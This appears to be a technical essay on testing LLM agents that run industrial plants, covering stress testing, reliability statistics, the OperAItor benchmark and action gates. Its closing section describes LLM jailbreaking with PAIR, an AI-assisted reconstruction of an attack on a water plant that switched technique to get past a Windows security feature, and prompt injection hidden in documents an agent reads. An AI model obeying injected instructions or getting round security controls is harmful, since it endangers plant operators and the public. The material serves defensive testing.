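An agent that starts the pump whenever the level rises would pass this scenario without understanding the situation. The tester therefore also needs a scenario from the "given when wrong" row. For example, an operator might raise the setpoint to 2 m, causing the level to rise, and the agent would pass only if it left the pump off.

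The same analysis applies to the software around the agent. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis, and treats the LLM, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call as controllers. It finds hazards such as unlogged LLM calls. In a plant, an action gate can approve a dangerous command, block the pump order, or approve the order too late. Each of these failures deserves a scenario.

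### Extending the set

Combining faults is the most obvious way to get more scenarios from a hazard analysis. Frempong-Kore and colleagues found 18 deviations in the controls of a dam's spillway gate. These make 153 pairs and 816 groups of three, so the number soon becomes unmanageable. Many combinations are also very unlikely if the faults are independent.

Faults aren't always independent. Frempong-Kore and colleagues point out that an attacker can coordinate several deviations to produce an outcome that conventional safeguards can't detect, and that safeguards that look separate may share a network. It makes sense to start with faults that share a cause. If one cabinet powers both the level sensor and the valve's position sensor, the tester should simulate losing both before combining the loss of either with a leak in another building.

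The tester can also keep the fault the same and change the agent's setup. Stormbreaker is a testbed from the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for LLMs and agents in power systems and other OT. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) explains that conventional benchmarks change only the model, although the result also depends on the instructions, prompts, skill guidance, tools and environment. Stormbreaker's "configuration transfer" lets users vary one or more of these components in a controlled experiment.

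Changing one component at a time from a baseline shows which change made the difference and leaves fewer configurations to test. With six components and three options each, the tester needs 13 configurations instead of all 729. Each comparison can still need many runs. To have an 80 percent chance of telling a 5 percent failure rate from a 10 percent one, the tester needs about 435 runs of each configuration.

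Testing one change at a time can miss problems that arise only when two changes are combined. In the example of the tank with the faulty sensor, the agent normally answers in 20 seconds and has to send the pump order within 70. Suppose a slower model and a longer manual each add 30 seconds. With either change alone, the order arrives at 50 seconds and the agent passes, but with both it arrives at 80 seconds and the plant trips.

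Stormbreaker's other approach, "limit discovery", makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. In the tank, the tester could increase the sensor error:

| Sensor reads low by | Time left to order the pump |
|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 110 s |
| 0.25 m | 80 s |
| 0.40 m | 50 s |
| 0.55 m | 20 s |

An agent that acts on its first reading can cope with errors of almost 0.55 m. A more cautious agent waits for a second reading and gives its order at 80 seconds, so it fails once the error reaches 0.25 m. An engineer can compare these limits with how far the real sensor is likely to drift. No agent that takes 20 seconds to answer can pass beyond 0.55 m, so runs with larger errors don't test its judgment.

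Because an LLM's answers vary, the limit is usually a range in which failures become more frequent, so the tester has to repeat each step. An agent may also notice that a reading is wrong by half a metre but miss an error of 20 cm, so passing a test with a large error doesn't guarantee passing one with a small error.

An LLM can also write scenarios in bulk. The generation prompt in *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) sets a quota of hard cases, each of which must ask for at least two outputs or actions, include an explicit constraint, and say what to do if, for example, data is missing. These requirements complicate the request without making the plant harder to control. For an agent with authority over equipment, someone still has to supply the physical fault and the rule for passing.

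### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing automates the search for dangerous combinations of disturbances. A program that learns by trial and error chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulation and tries to make the system fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed the method for systems such as aircraft collision avoidance.

Almost any system will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough, so the program looks for the most likely failure. Let s be the state of the simulation at each step, x the disturbance at that step, and p(x | s) the probability of that disturbance in that state. Over a run of k steps, the program tries to

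maximise p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × … × p(xₖ | sₖ), on condition that the run ends in a failure.

Suppose the tank's inlet valve jams in one run in 1,000, and the level sensor reads low in one in 200. If the faults are independent, a failure that needs both has a probability of 1/1,000 × 1/200, or five in a million. A failure that needs the jammed valve and two lost messages, each with a probability of 1 in 50, has a probability of 0.4 in a million, so the search should return the first failure, which is more likely.

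The tester guides the program with points. At each step, the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which penalizes less likely disturbances more. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A run that ends in failure earns a bonus. A run that ends safely loses points according to its "miss distance", or how far it was from failure. For the tank, this could be the gap between the highest true level and 2.4 m. Without this penalty, the points wouldn't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run.

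Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system then under development for airliners. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond to the first warning, so the advice was out of date by the time the pilot followed it. An agent that waits for human approval could have the same problem.

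In the other 82 encounters, the result was inconclusive. Either no collision was possible from that starting point, or the search had failed to find one.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for disturbances that make one fail and not the other. Plant owners could use it after a supplier updates an agent's model, to look for failures that the old version avoided.

LLM agents make failures harder to reproduce and the search slower. The version of the method that Lee and colleagues used on ACAS X replays a run exactly by reusing its random seeds, the numbers that determine every random choice. An LLM on a supplier's server may answer differently the second time, so the same seeds won't always reproduce the failure. If the agent takes a minute for each run of the tank, 2,000 runs take 33 hours for a single starting condition, unless several copies of the plant run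 at once.

### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose an agent passes every run. How often might it still fail? Let p be its true probability of failure in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability of passing all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

When p is large, a long clean series is very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a series less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

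p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 150 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails in at most 2 percent of runs, or one in 50. Lowering that bound to 1 percent takes 299 runs without a failure. The 95 percent confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one test series in 20 would have no failures.

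One failure in 150 runs raises the bound from 2 to about 3 percent, and a bound of 1 percent then requires 473 runs. If the developers change the agent to correct the failure, they should restart the count, because the correction may have introduced a new fault.

### Why the runs need to differ

The formula applies only to whatever the runs sample. If all 299 runs repeat the jammed-valve scenario, the 1 percent bound applies only to that scenario.

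An agent might work well in 95 percent of scenarios and always fail in the remaining 5 percent. A tester who picks one scenario at random and runs it 300 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing no failures. With 30 random scenarios and ten runs of each, the chance of missing the problem is still 21 percent. With 300 random scenarios and one run of each, it is less than one in a million.

Repeats are still necessary, because it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that occurs in one run out of ten. A sensible plan is to run many scenarios a few times each, then repeat the most dangerous ones hundreds of times. The LLM must generate a new answer in each run, because if the software stores the first answer and reuses it, 150 runs provide no more evidence than one.

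The bound applies to the plant as a whole only if the tester draws scenarios at random, with each kind of situation as frequent as it is in service. A list from a hazard analysis does not meet this condition because it consists almost entirely of emergencies. A failure rate of 10 percent on the list could correspond to a much lower rate in service. It could also understate the failure rate in emergencies if the list leaves out the ones the agent handles worst.

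The distortion is greatest when a program has searched for failures. Lee and colleagues found a near-collision in 18 percent of the encounters they searched. In ordinary random simulations based on the same model of air traffic, another prototype of ACAS X had a near-collision in about one of every 5,700 encounters, or 0.017 percent. The search exaggerated the rate about a thousandfold because it was designed to find failures worth fixing.

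### From runs to hours

Safety engineers often express reliability per hour of operation. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protective function that acts only when something goes wrong, each level limits the probability of failure per demand. For a function that works continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The same reasoning as before gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to show either at 95 percent confidence:

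| Level | Failures per demand, below | Clean demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

At the lowest level, demonstrating a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. These levels apply to safety functions, not to an agent that adjusts setpoints, but they show how far even a good test record falls short of what engineers expect from equipment that people's lives depend on.

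According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at level 4 but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

### The limits of reliability testing

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing alone can't establish very high reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who knows only that a program has run for a time t without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t without failing is only one half, so 1,000 hours without failure give even odds of another 1,000. To conclude after 1,000 hours that the program will probably run for a million, the observer must essentially have believed this before the test began.

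Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent ones appear first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures increased 3.6 times from the 40th failure to the 130th, but the total testing time increased almost 12 times.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. The expected wait for the first failure is more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

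Butler and Finelli allow one exception, which matters for industrial agents. A system that makes few decisions may be testable if a simulator can run through them much faster than real time. If each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to the same target takes 1.14 million years for a system that makes ten decisions a second, but only 1.32 years for one that makes a single decision a day. They warn that systems that make decisions less often usually take longer over each one, which cancels much of the gain.

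An LLM agent is slow in this way, and its thinking time limits the tank simulation to three times the speed of the plant. The 300,000 simulated hours for level 1 would then take 100,000 hours of real time, or about six weeks with 100 copies running at once. The agent would have to answer 18 million times. This is expensive but possible, whereas level 4 would take the same 100 copies 114 years.

Even the six-week test would be convincing only if its simulated hours resembled real ones, with faults as frequent and varied as in the plant. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on where it is used, and that results from one environment don't predict those in another. They regard stress testing as a help in finding software faults, not as a way to measure reliability.

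Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, advise designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection has to provide the rest of the required reliability. The tank's level switch is one such protection. They recall that the requirement that prompted their argument was a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, which is far stricter than most plants would set for an agent.

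### Making rare failures common

Rare-event sampling partly solves this problem. Its basic form, importance sampling, makes rare disturbances common in the simulation, then corrects for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the probability of the failure's disturbances in the real plant divided by their probability in the test.

Suppose that in one shift out of 100,000, the tank's inlet valve jams while the level sensor reads low. The tester includes this combination in half of 1,000 runs, and the agent fails in 50 of those 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is one in a million shifts. Ordinary random simulation would need about a million shifts to produce one such failure.

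The tester may not know which disturbances to make more common. The cross-entropy method finds them in stages. It runs a batch of simulations, keeps those that came closest to failure, makes their disturbances more likely in the next batch, and repeats. Lee and colleagues note that researchers have used both methods to find rare events faster. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists verification for rare events among the open problems for LLM agents.

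The saving depends on several assumptions. The tester must know how often the faults occur in the real plant. If the valve and the sensor fail together ten times as often as assumed, perhaps because they share a power supply, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The test must give every route to failure some chance, because a fault that nobody included adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. The simulated plant must respond as the real one would, and the agent must behave in the test as it does in service.

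The method therefore replaces millions of hours of testing with knowledge about the plant, and the result can't be more certain than that knowledge. To be cautious, Littlewood and Strigini suggest assuming that the system fails whenever one of the method's assumptions is false. If there is a one in 1,000 chance per shift that something outside the fault model happens, the tester can't claim a failure rate below one in 1,000 shifts, even if the simulation gives one in a million.

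Deliberate attacks are the hardest case for this approach. Engineers can use maintenance records to estimate how often sensor faults occur, but an attacker chooses when to act and which faults to combine, and may pick a combination because it would almost never happen by chance. Weighting that combination by its natural frequency would almost remove it from the estimate.

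## Failures under equipment faults and outages

Pumps fail, valves jam and connections drop without any attacker. An agent is supposed to limit the damage, but it can also add to it, and a failed run doesn't by itself show what the agent did wrong. In the tank, it could go wrong in at least five ways:

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis | Blames a faulty sensor for the rising level and leaves the standby pump off |
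| Right diagnosis, harmful action | Recognises the jammed inlet valve, but closes the outlet to isolate the tank, which then fills twice as fast |
| Action too late | Orders the standby pump at 140 seconds, when only an order before 130 could prevent the trip |
| Needless intervention | Starts the pump although the level is rising only because an operator raised the setpoint |
| Failure to hand over | Keeps ordering a pump that won't start, and never calls the operator |

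Each failure needs a different remedy. A better manual may correct a wrong diagnosis, but it won't help an agent that answers too slowly. To tell the failures apart, the tester needs a log of the agent's diagnosis, its commands and their timing. The tester should also run the same fault with no agent. If the plant does better without the agent, the agent did harm, even if its commands looked sensible.

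### Measuring resilience

A plant that runs at half output for an hour is better off than one that stops, so testers need more than a pass or a fail. One measure is the area lost under the performance curve. Let P(t) be the plant's output at time t as a fraction of its normal output. Over a run of length T,

production lost = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − P(t)) dt

Suppose a fault halves a plant's output for one hour, and output then climbs steadily back to normal over the next hour. The plant loses 0.5 hours of full production in the first hour. In the second hour, the shortfall shrinks from one half to zero, averaging one quarter, so the plant loses another 0.25 hours. The total loss is 0.75 hours of full production, or three tonnes if the plant normally makes four tonnes an hour.

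A complete shutdown of 45 minutes loses exactly the same amount of production. To distinguish the two cases, the tester also needs the time to recovery (two hours in the first case, 45 minutes in the second) and the number of plant stops (zero in the first, one in the second). Stops are worth counting separately because restarting a plant takes work and energy that the production figure doesn't include.

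None of these numbers shows how close the plant came to a trip. Vyas and Mercangöz use a margin for this in OperAItor, their simulated reactor and distillation column. For an upper limit it is

margin = (limit − current value) / (limit − normal value)

The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. If the tank's normal level is 1.3 m and it trips at 2.4 m, a level of 1.8 m leaves a margin of 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55. The plant's margin is the smallest among its monitored variables. An agent that keeps output at 100 percent while the margin falls to 0.02 loses no production, but a slightly larger disturbance would have stopped the plant.

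All these measures depend on when the run ends. If the tester ends the run during the recovery, the lost production looks smaller than it is. OperAItor therefore runs each scenario for at least two hours, and for at least an hour after the last fault ends.

### Twenty faults in a simulated plant

The OperAItor plant is hypothetical. Its reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and its column separates the acetone from the leftover isopropanol. A condenser at the top of the column cools the vapour to a liquid, which collects in a drum. One pump returns part of this liquid to the column as reflux, and another sends out the rest as product. Eight controllers hold the plant steady, five pumps have standbys, and 11 independent safety functions monitor the true state of the process. Six of these functions stop the plant when triggered.

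Half of the 20 scenarios contain one fault, and the others combine two or three. Without an agent, 18 of them end in a stop. They fall into five groups:

| Main fault | Scenarios | Time from first fault to stop, without an agent | Possible rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pump fails and its standby works | 8 | 7 to 71 minutes | Start the standby |
| The hydrogen vent is restricted, the pressure sensor reads low, or both | 3 | About 3 hours | Keep the reactor and column in balance |
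| The drum leaks | 3 | About 36 minutes | Draw less liquid from the drum |
| The condenser loses most of its cooling | 4 | 9 to 13 minutes | No single permitted action |
| The reactor outlet is restricted, or the heater sticks at full power | 2 | No stop | None needed |

Eight scenarios have a fairly simple remedy, although some add a second or third fault that complicates it. Each fault ends at a fixed time, at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped without intervention. The agent has to keep the plant running until then and through the recovery.

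The agent can issue up to three commands at a time. It can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can't bypass a safety function.

### Right diagnosis, wrong action

The agents had greater weaknesses than diagnosis. Statistical monitoring first detects an abnormality, and a diagnosis step then ranks the possible faults. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, ranked a true fault first in 15 of the 20 scenarios, and a simple program that compares symptoms with a catalogue did so in 14. Both ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario. Most errors came from faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that reads low.

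Choosing the action was harder. In one scenario the drum leaked and an unchecked agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. The controller then drew off more product, which emptied the drum faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. A better plan reduced the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column. The column then needed less reflux, and the drum did not run empty before the leak ended.

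In another scenario, the restricted vent would have stopped the plant after almost three hours without the agent. The agent repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure setpoint, and the plant was still running when the fault ended. But these changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column. The drum ran low about 50 minutes after the fault ended, so a test that stopped at the end of the fault would have recorded a success.

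More information didn't reliably help. Vyas and Mercangöz repeated six of the failures and gave the agents an operating manual, descriptions of how the process behaves and extra material on the control loops. In several trials GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini still proposed more reflux while the drum was draining, which would have emptied it sooner.

### Five ways to check a proposed action

OperAItor compares five ways of deciding whether a proposed command reaches the plant. In each, software first checks that the command exists and that any setpoint is within its permitted range. The five differ, for example, in how they handle the order to lower a leaking drum's level setpoint.

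**No further check.** The first valid command goes to the plant, so the harmful order takes effect.

The **LLM judge** is a second call to the same model. It reads the proposal, the plant data and the diagnosis, and checks the proposal against written criteria, such as whether the action addresses the fault and moves the process away from its limits. It does no calculations. If the model tends to lower the setpoint when a drum leaks, the judge may well approve that action.

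The digital twin software copies the simulated plant and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead, once with the proposal and once with no action. Here, the drum would run low sooner with the proposal, so the software would reject the order. It looks first for a plan that fully restores the plant. If there isn't one, it can choose a plan that only improves on taking no action, for example by delaying a trip. It then schedules another decision ten minutes later.

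ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) requires the agent to submit a record with each command, and fixed rules check the record in four stages. The record must be complete, its evidence must appear in a trusted log of plant data, it must name the relevant hazard, and the command must fit the agent's authority, the plant's operating mode and the written procedures. A diagnosis written by an LLM doesn't count as evidence. These rules would stop an agent from opening the reactor's blowdown valve without evidence of high pressure. They don't predict a command's consequences, so a well-documented command to lower the drum's setpoint could pass.

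**ADMIT rules with a projection** add a fifth stage, a 30-minute simulation. The software rejects a proposal if the plant would cross a protective limit, or if the lowest margin would fall more than 0.2 below the lowest margin with no action. Unlike the digital twin, it doesn't look for the least bad option. It would reject a plan that delays a trip by 15 minutes, because the plant would still cross the limit.

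The agent gets up to four attempts per decision. If none passes, the judge and both versions of the rules send nothing to the plant, but the twin can still send its best partial remedy. Rejecting every attempt prevents the agent from doing harm but leaves the fault in place, which leads to a stop in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

### What the checks achieved

Vyas and Mercangöz ran four language models with all five arrangements. The agent made one decision per fault and decided again only if an urgent new alarm appeared or another pump failed. The table shows how many of 20 scenarios ended in a stop.

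| Check | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Seconds per decision, GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 | 20 |
| Digital twin | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 | 118 |
| ADMIT rules | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 28 |
| ADMIT rules with projection | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 99 |

There were 18 stops without an agent. GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 and Mistral each had 7 without a check and between 5 and 8 with one, so most of the improvement came from having an agent. Each combination ran once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

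The money figures add little to these counts, because the benchmark charges $20,000 for every stop. Those charges make up about 90 percent of the gap between the unaided plant and one with no faults, which is about $399,000. The checked agents with the three larger models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of that gap.

The choice of check clearly mattered only for Llama, the smallest model. It had 13 stops unchecked, 15 with a judge built from the same model, and 7 with the ADMIT rules. In the four scenarios where a single pump fails, the unchecked Llama agent issued no command at all, but with the rules it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Blocking dangerous commands therefore does not explain the improvement in these scenarios. The form the agent had to fill in, and the feedback when it made mistakes, probably steered it towards a usable command. The ADMIT arrangements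 also used an LLM to plan, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the rules alone.

This also helps explain why the digital twin helped Llama so little. A check can only choose among the plans the model proposes, so even an accurate forecast is of little use if all of them are bad.

Checks mattered more when the agent acted more often. In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. It had 9 stops without checks and 11 with the judge, but 5 with the twin, 5 with the ADMIT rules and 6 with the rules and projection. Acting more often gives an agent more chances to do harm, so a filter helps more. The two sets of runs also used different diagnosis methods and feedback, so they don't isolate the effect of acting more often.

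The rules also have gaps. In a separate offline test, they blocked a scripted agent's deliberately inadmissible proposals in only 12 of 20 cases.

### An exact twin and a stopped clock

The digital twin in these tests is an exact copy of the simulated plant. It has the same equations, starts from the hidden true state, and includes every fault active at that moment. If the drum is leaking, the twin includes the leak at its true size, even if the agent has misdiagnosed it. A twin of a real plant would have to estimate all this from sensors, so its forecasts would be worse. The projection in the ADMIT arrangement has the same advantage. Even perfect forecasts left Qwen3 and Mistral with the same 7 stops as no check at all.

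The 30-minute forecast horizon is a separate weakness. Without intervention, the restricted vent takes almost three hours to stop the plant, so a forecast made early in the fault shows no harm from doing nothing.

Pausing the plant during each decision also favours the slower checks. If the pump that supplies reflux fails, the unaided plant stops after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, monitoring took up to two minutes to confirm this fault. Qwen3 with the twin took 336 seconds per decision on average, so if confirmation took the full two minutes, its command would arrive about 7.6 minutes after the failure, when the plant had already stopped. The same model without a check took 66 seconds, so its command would arrive almost four minutes before the plant stopped.

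### When no single action works

In the four condenser scenarios, cooling falls to a fifth of its normal effectiveness. Less vapour turns to liquid, so pressure builds up at the top of the column while the drum runs low. Vyas and Mercangöz looked for a remedy with a program that could simulate each candidate action before choosing one. It tried standby pumps, feed changes, blowdown, emergency cooling and new temperature setpoints. No single action kept the plant within its limits, and the program escalated in all four cases. A sequence of actions or extra equipment might still work.

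A stop in these scenarios is therefore weak evidence against an agent. A fairer test would check whether the agent recognised that it could not save production and told an operator early enough for a controlled shutdown. OperAItor's main test can't check this because the agents have no command for calling an operator. It also counts one stop whether an agent gives up at once or keeps trying to save production until the trip.

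To score handover, the tester can work out the latest time at which it would still help. In the tank with the jammed inlet valve, the pump order must arrive by 130 seconds, so an operator who needs 60 seconds to understand the situation must get the call by 70 seconds. The agent answers at 20 and 80 seconds, so if it uses its first answer to order the valve shut, it can't call for help until 80 seconds, which is too late.

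The score must also penalise unnecessary calls to the operator, because an agent that hands over every fault would never miss a deadline. One way is to count the recoverable faults that the agent handed over separately from the unrecoverable faults that it did not.

### The cost of needless action

Every OperAItor scenario contains a fault, so the benchmark gives little information about agents that intervene when nothing is wrong. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) shows the downsides of such interventions in an agent that responds to intruders. Le and Stadler trained the agent, which uses no LLM, by reinforcement learning to protect an emulated network with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks.

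The agent can't see the intruder, so it uses six counts of network packets, received every 30 seconds, to estimate how far an attack has progressed. It can then wait, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine and changes its password and network address, which shuts out the intruder but can interrupt the process. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) states that "the plant absorbs the outage".

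The agent learns to keep its total cost low. A tank process that an attacker has corrupted costs 10 points per 30-second step, and a reset of that process costs 3. A reset of a supervisory computer costs 2, so resetting everything costs 12. Let q be the probability that the attacker has corrupted a tank process, and suppose that the corruption would otherwise last n steps. Leaving aside the other costs, a reset is worthwhile if

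10 × n × q > 3

If the corruption would last one step, the agent should reset the process when q, the probability that the process is corrupted, exceeds 30 percent. If it would last ten steps (five minutes), the agent should reset when q exceeds 3 percent. At that lower threshold, 97 of every 100 resets would reboot a healthy process.

This may be reasonable for a water tank that can do without its controller for a moment. In a plant where each reboot stops production, a 3-point penalty would be far too low. If the penalty for a reset were 60 points, the agent should wait until q exceeded 60 percent in the same ten-step case. The penalties largely determine how often the agent intervenes, so a process engineer should set them.

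The physical effect of a reset also depends on when it happens. Suppose the PLC on the filling tank takes 60 seconds to restart and the inlet valve stays open. At 5 mm a second, the level rises by 30 cm, which is harmless if it starts at 1.5 m but causes a trip if it starts at 2.2 m. Le and Stadler's model treats resets as taking effect immediately and represents the disruption only as a cost. They leave operational safety to future work.

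The best agent performed nearly as well against three kinds of attacker as one that could see the whole state of the network. Pogorelec points out that the best agent relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender wouldn't have. The results are also total costs, which can hide needless action. A total of 30 points could come from ten resets of healthy processes or from three steps of corruption.

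An attacker is active in every trial here, but a real plant may go months without one. At one decision every 30 seconds, the agent makes 2,880 decisions a day. If it needlessly resets something in one out of every 1,000 intervals without an attack, it will interrupt the plant about three times a day. Testers should include long runs in which nothing is wrong and report the number of needless actions per day.

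### Losing the agent

The agent can fail, just like other equipment. Its model may run on a supplier's server, its tools may depend on several databases, and a network connects them all. Testers can make these components fail on purpose, just as they jam a valve.

The simplest test cuts off the model service. In OperAItor the controllers and safety functions keep running, so if the service fails before the agent can act on a fault, the result should match the runs without an agent, which had 18 stops in 20 scenarios. A real control room would have operators who could step in, so the test should also measure how soon an alarm alerts them that the agent has stopped working.

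The tester should also cut the service halfway through a plan. Suppose the service fails after the agent has started the tank's standby pump. A repair team then shuts off the supply to free the jammed inlet valve. With both pumps running and nothing coming in, the level falls by 1 cm a second, and a tank filled to 1.8 m is empty in three minutes. The agent would have stopped the pump, but it can't while the service is down. Each unfinished action therefore needs to be assigned either to an operator who sees a list of them or to a controller that reverses them automatically.

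A late reply can do more harm than no reply. If the order to start the standby pump arrives five minutes late, after the supply has stopped, the pump will help drain the tank. Commands should therefore carry an expiry time, and the tester should delay some commands past that time to confirm that the control system discards them. Repeated requests need a similar test. If the software times out, resends its request and then receives both replies, an order to raise the setpoint by 10 cm may take effect twice, whereas repeating an order to set it to 1.4 m would do no harm.

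A time limit with a safety fallback, as in the design by Vyas and colleagues, needs a timer on separate hardware, because a timer on the agent's own computer could fail along with it. Testers can check this by switching off the agent's computer and seeing whether the fallback still starts.

Stale data is harder to notice because nothing appears to have failed. A tool may lose its connection to the plant and keep returning the last value it received. If the tank's reading is two minutes old, the screen could show 1.5 m when the true level is 2.1 m. If the agent then starts the pump, it sees no change in the level and may conclude that the pump has failed and try something more drastic.

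The tester can run this case twice, once with the old reading's original timestamp and once with the current time. An agent that fails the first version isn't checking timestamps. In the second version, the agent can detect the fault only by noticing that the value never changes, when a real measurement usually varies a little, or that it disagrees with the flow through the tank. These accidental errors are easier to catch than readings that an attacker has falsified to agree with one another.

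### Returning to manual control

Testers should check that the agent sends no further commands after an operator switches to manual control, including any still waiting in a queue. Otherwise the agent may reopen a valve that the operator has closed. Testers should also check the return to automatic control. OperAItor's controllers start from the valve's current position when they resume control, which avoids a sudden jump. Similarly, an agent that resumes control after an hour should discard its old plan and take new readings from the plant before it acts.

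Operators also need to know what the agent did, so they should have the control system's log as well as the agent's own summary. A good test of the handover gives operators that log and the normal screens during a fault, and measures the time until they take the right action.

If the agent alone fails, the operators still have their screens and the automatic controllers. A wider outage could disable those too. In 2026, the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central SCADA or distributed control. Fifteen percent said they were fully capable, according to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*. 34 percent said they were partially capable, and 40 percent didn't know.

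These are opinions, not measured results, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). But the large share of respondents who didn't know is still informative, and 16 percent said they had never formally tested their resilience plans.

Forty-eight hours is not an extreme requirement. The previous year's survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), found that 22 percent of incidents took two to seven days to fix after the attack was contained, and 19 percent took more than a month. In the 2026 survey, 31 percent of ransomware incidents kept a facility or system down for eight to 30 days.

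Testers can use a simulation to see how long operators can hold the process with local controls alone, after removing first the agent and then the central screens. Someone would have to watch the tank's gauge and turn a valve, which is easy for an hour but takes several shifts of staff over two days. The simulation can't show whether the plant has enough people who know how to do this work. In the 2026 survey, 68 percent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. An agent that takes over routine work could increase the dependence on a few key people, because newer operators would get less practice at running the plant themselves.

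## Red-teaming the agent inside the simulation

Red-teaming adds an opponent to the simulation, a person or program that deliberately tries to make the system fail. Unlike a fault such as a jammed valve, an opponent can watch how the agent responds and try something else. For an industrial agent, red-teaming combines the methods used to attack language models with those used to attack industrial networks, which developed separately.

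### Two kinds of red-teaming

Red teams attack language models with text prompts, usually to make a model write something its developers forbid. A person or another LLM then decides whether the attack succeeded. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes how testers first wrote these prompts by hand and later had LLMs write them. In PAIR, for example, an attacking LLM repeatedly refines its prompt against a target whose internals it can't see.

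Red teams for industrial networks imitate a known attacker or attack step by step to find out which weaknesses it exploits and whether the defenders notice. Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did this on a model of a water treatment plant, with the LLM Claude carrying out the steps. The laboratory estimates that Claude reconstructed the attack in three hours instead of several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. At that speed, a team can repeat the attack after each change to the defences to see whether the change worked. In one run, a prepared tool for getting past a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known technique, whereas a fixed script would have stopped. The test used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, and newer models have since overtaken it.

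| | Language model | Industrial network | Industrial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's replies | Computers, devices and the people who watch them | The agent with its tools, action gate and operators |
| Method | Prompts, often written by another LLM | The steps of a known intruder | Messages and documents that change with the agent's responses |
| Success | Forbidden text | Control of a machine, or an intrusion nobody notices | An unsafe state in the simulated plant |

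How a test measures success matters most. A test that judges only the agent's text would miss the command "Stop the standby pump", which looks harmless but leads to a trip when the tank's inlet valve is jammed open. It would also fail an agent that wrote something its developers forbid, even if the agent ran the tank perfectly.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

The typical attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which someone places text in the agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to talk to the agent, because the text can sit in a document that the agent opens later during its ordinary work. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* calls this route a central problem in red-teaming agents.

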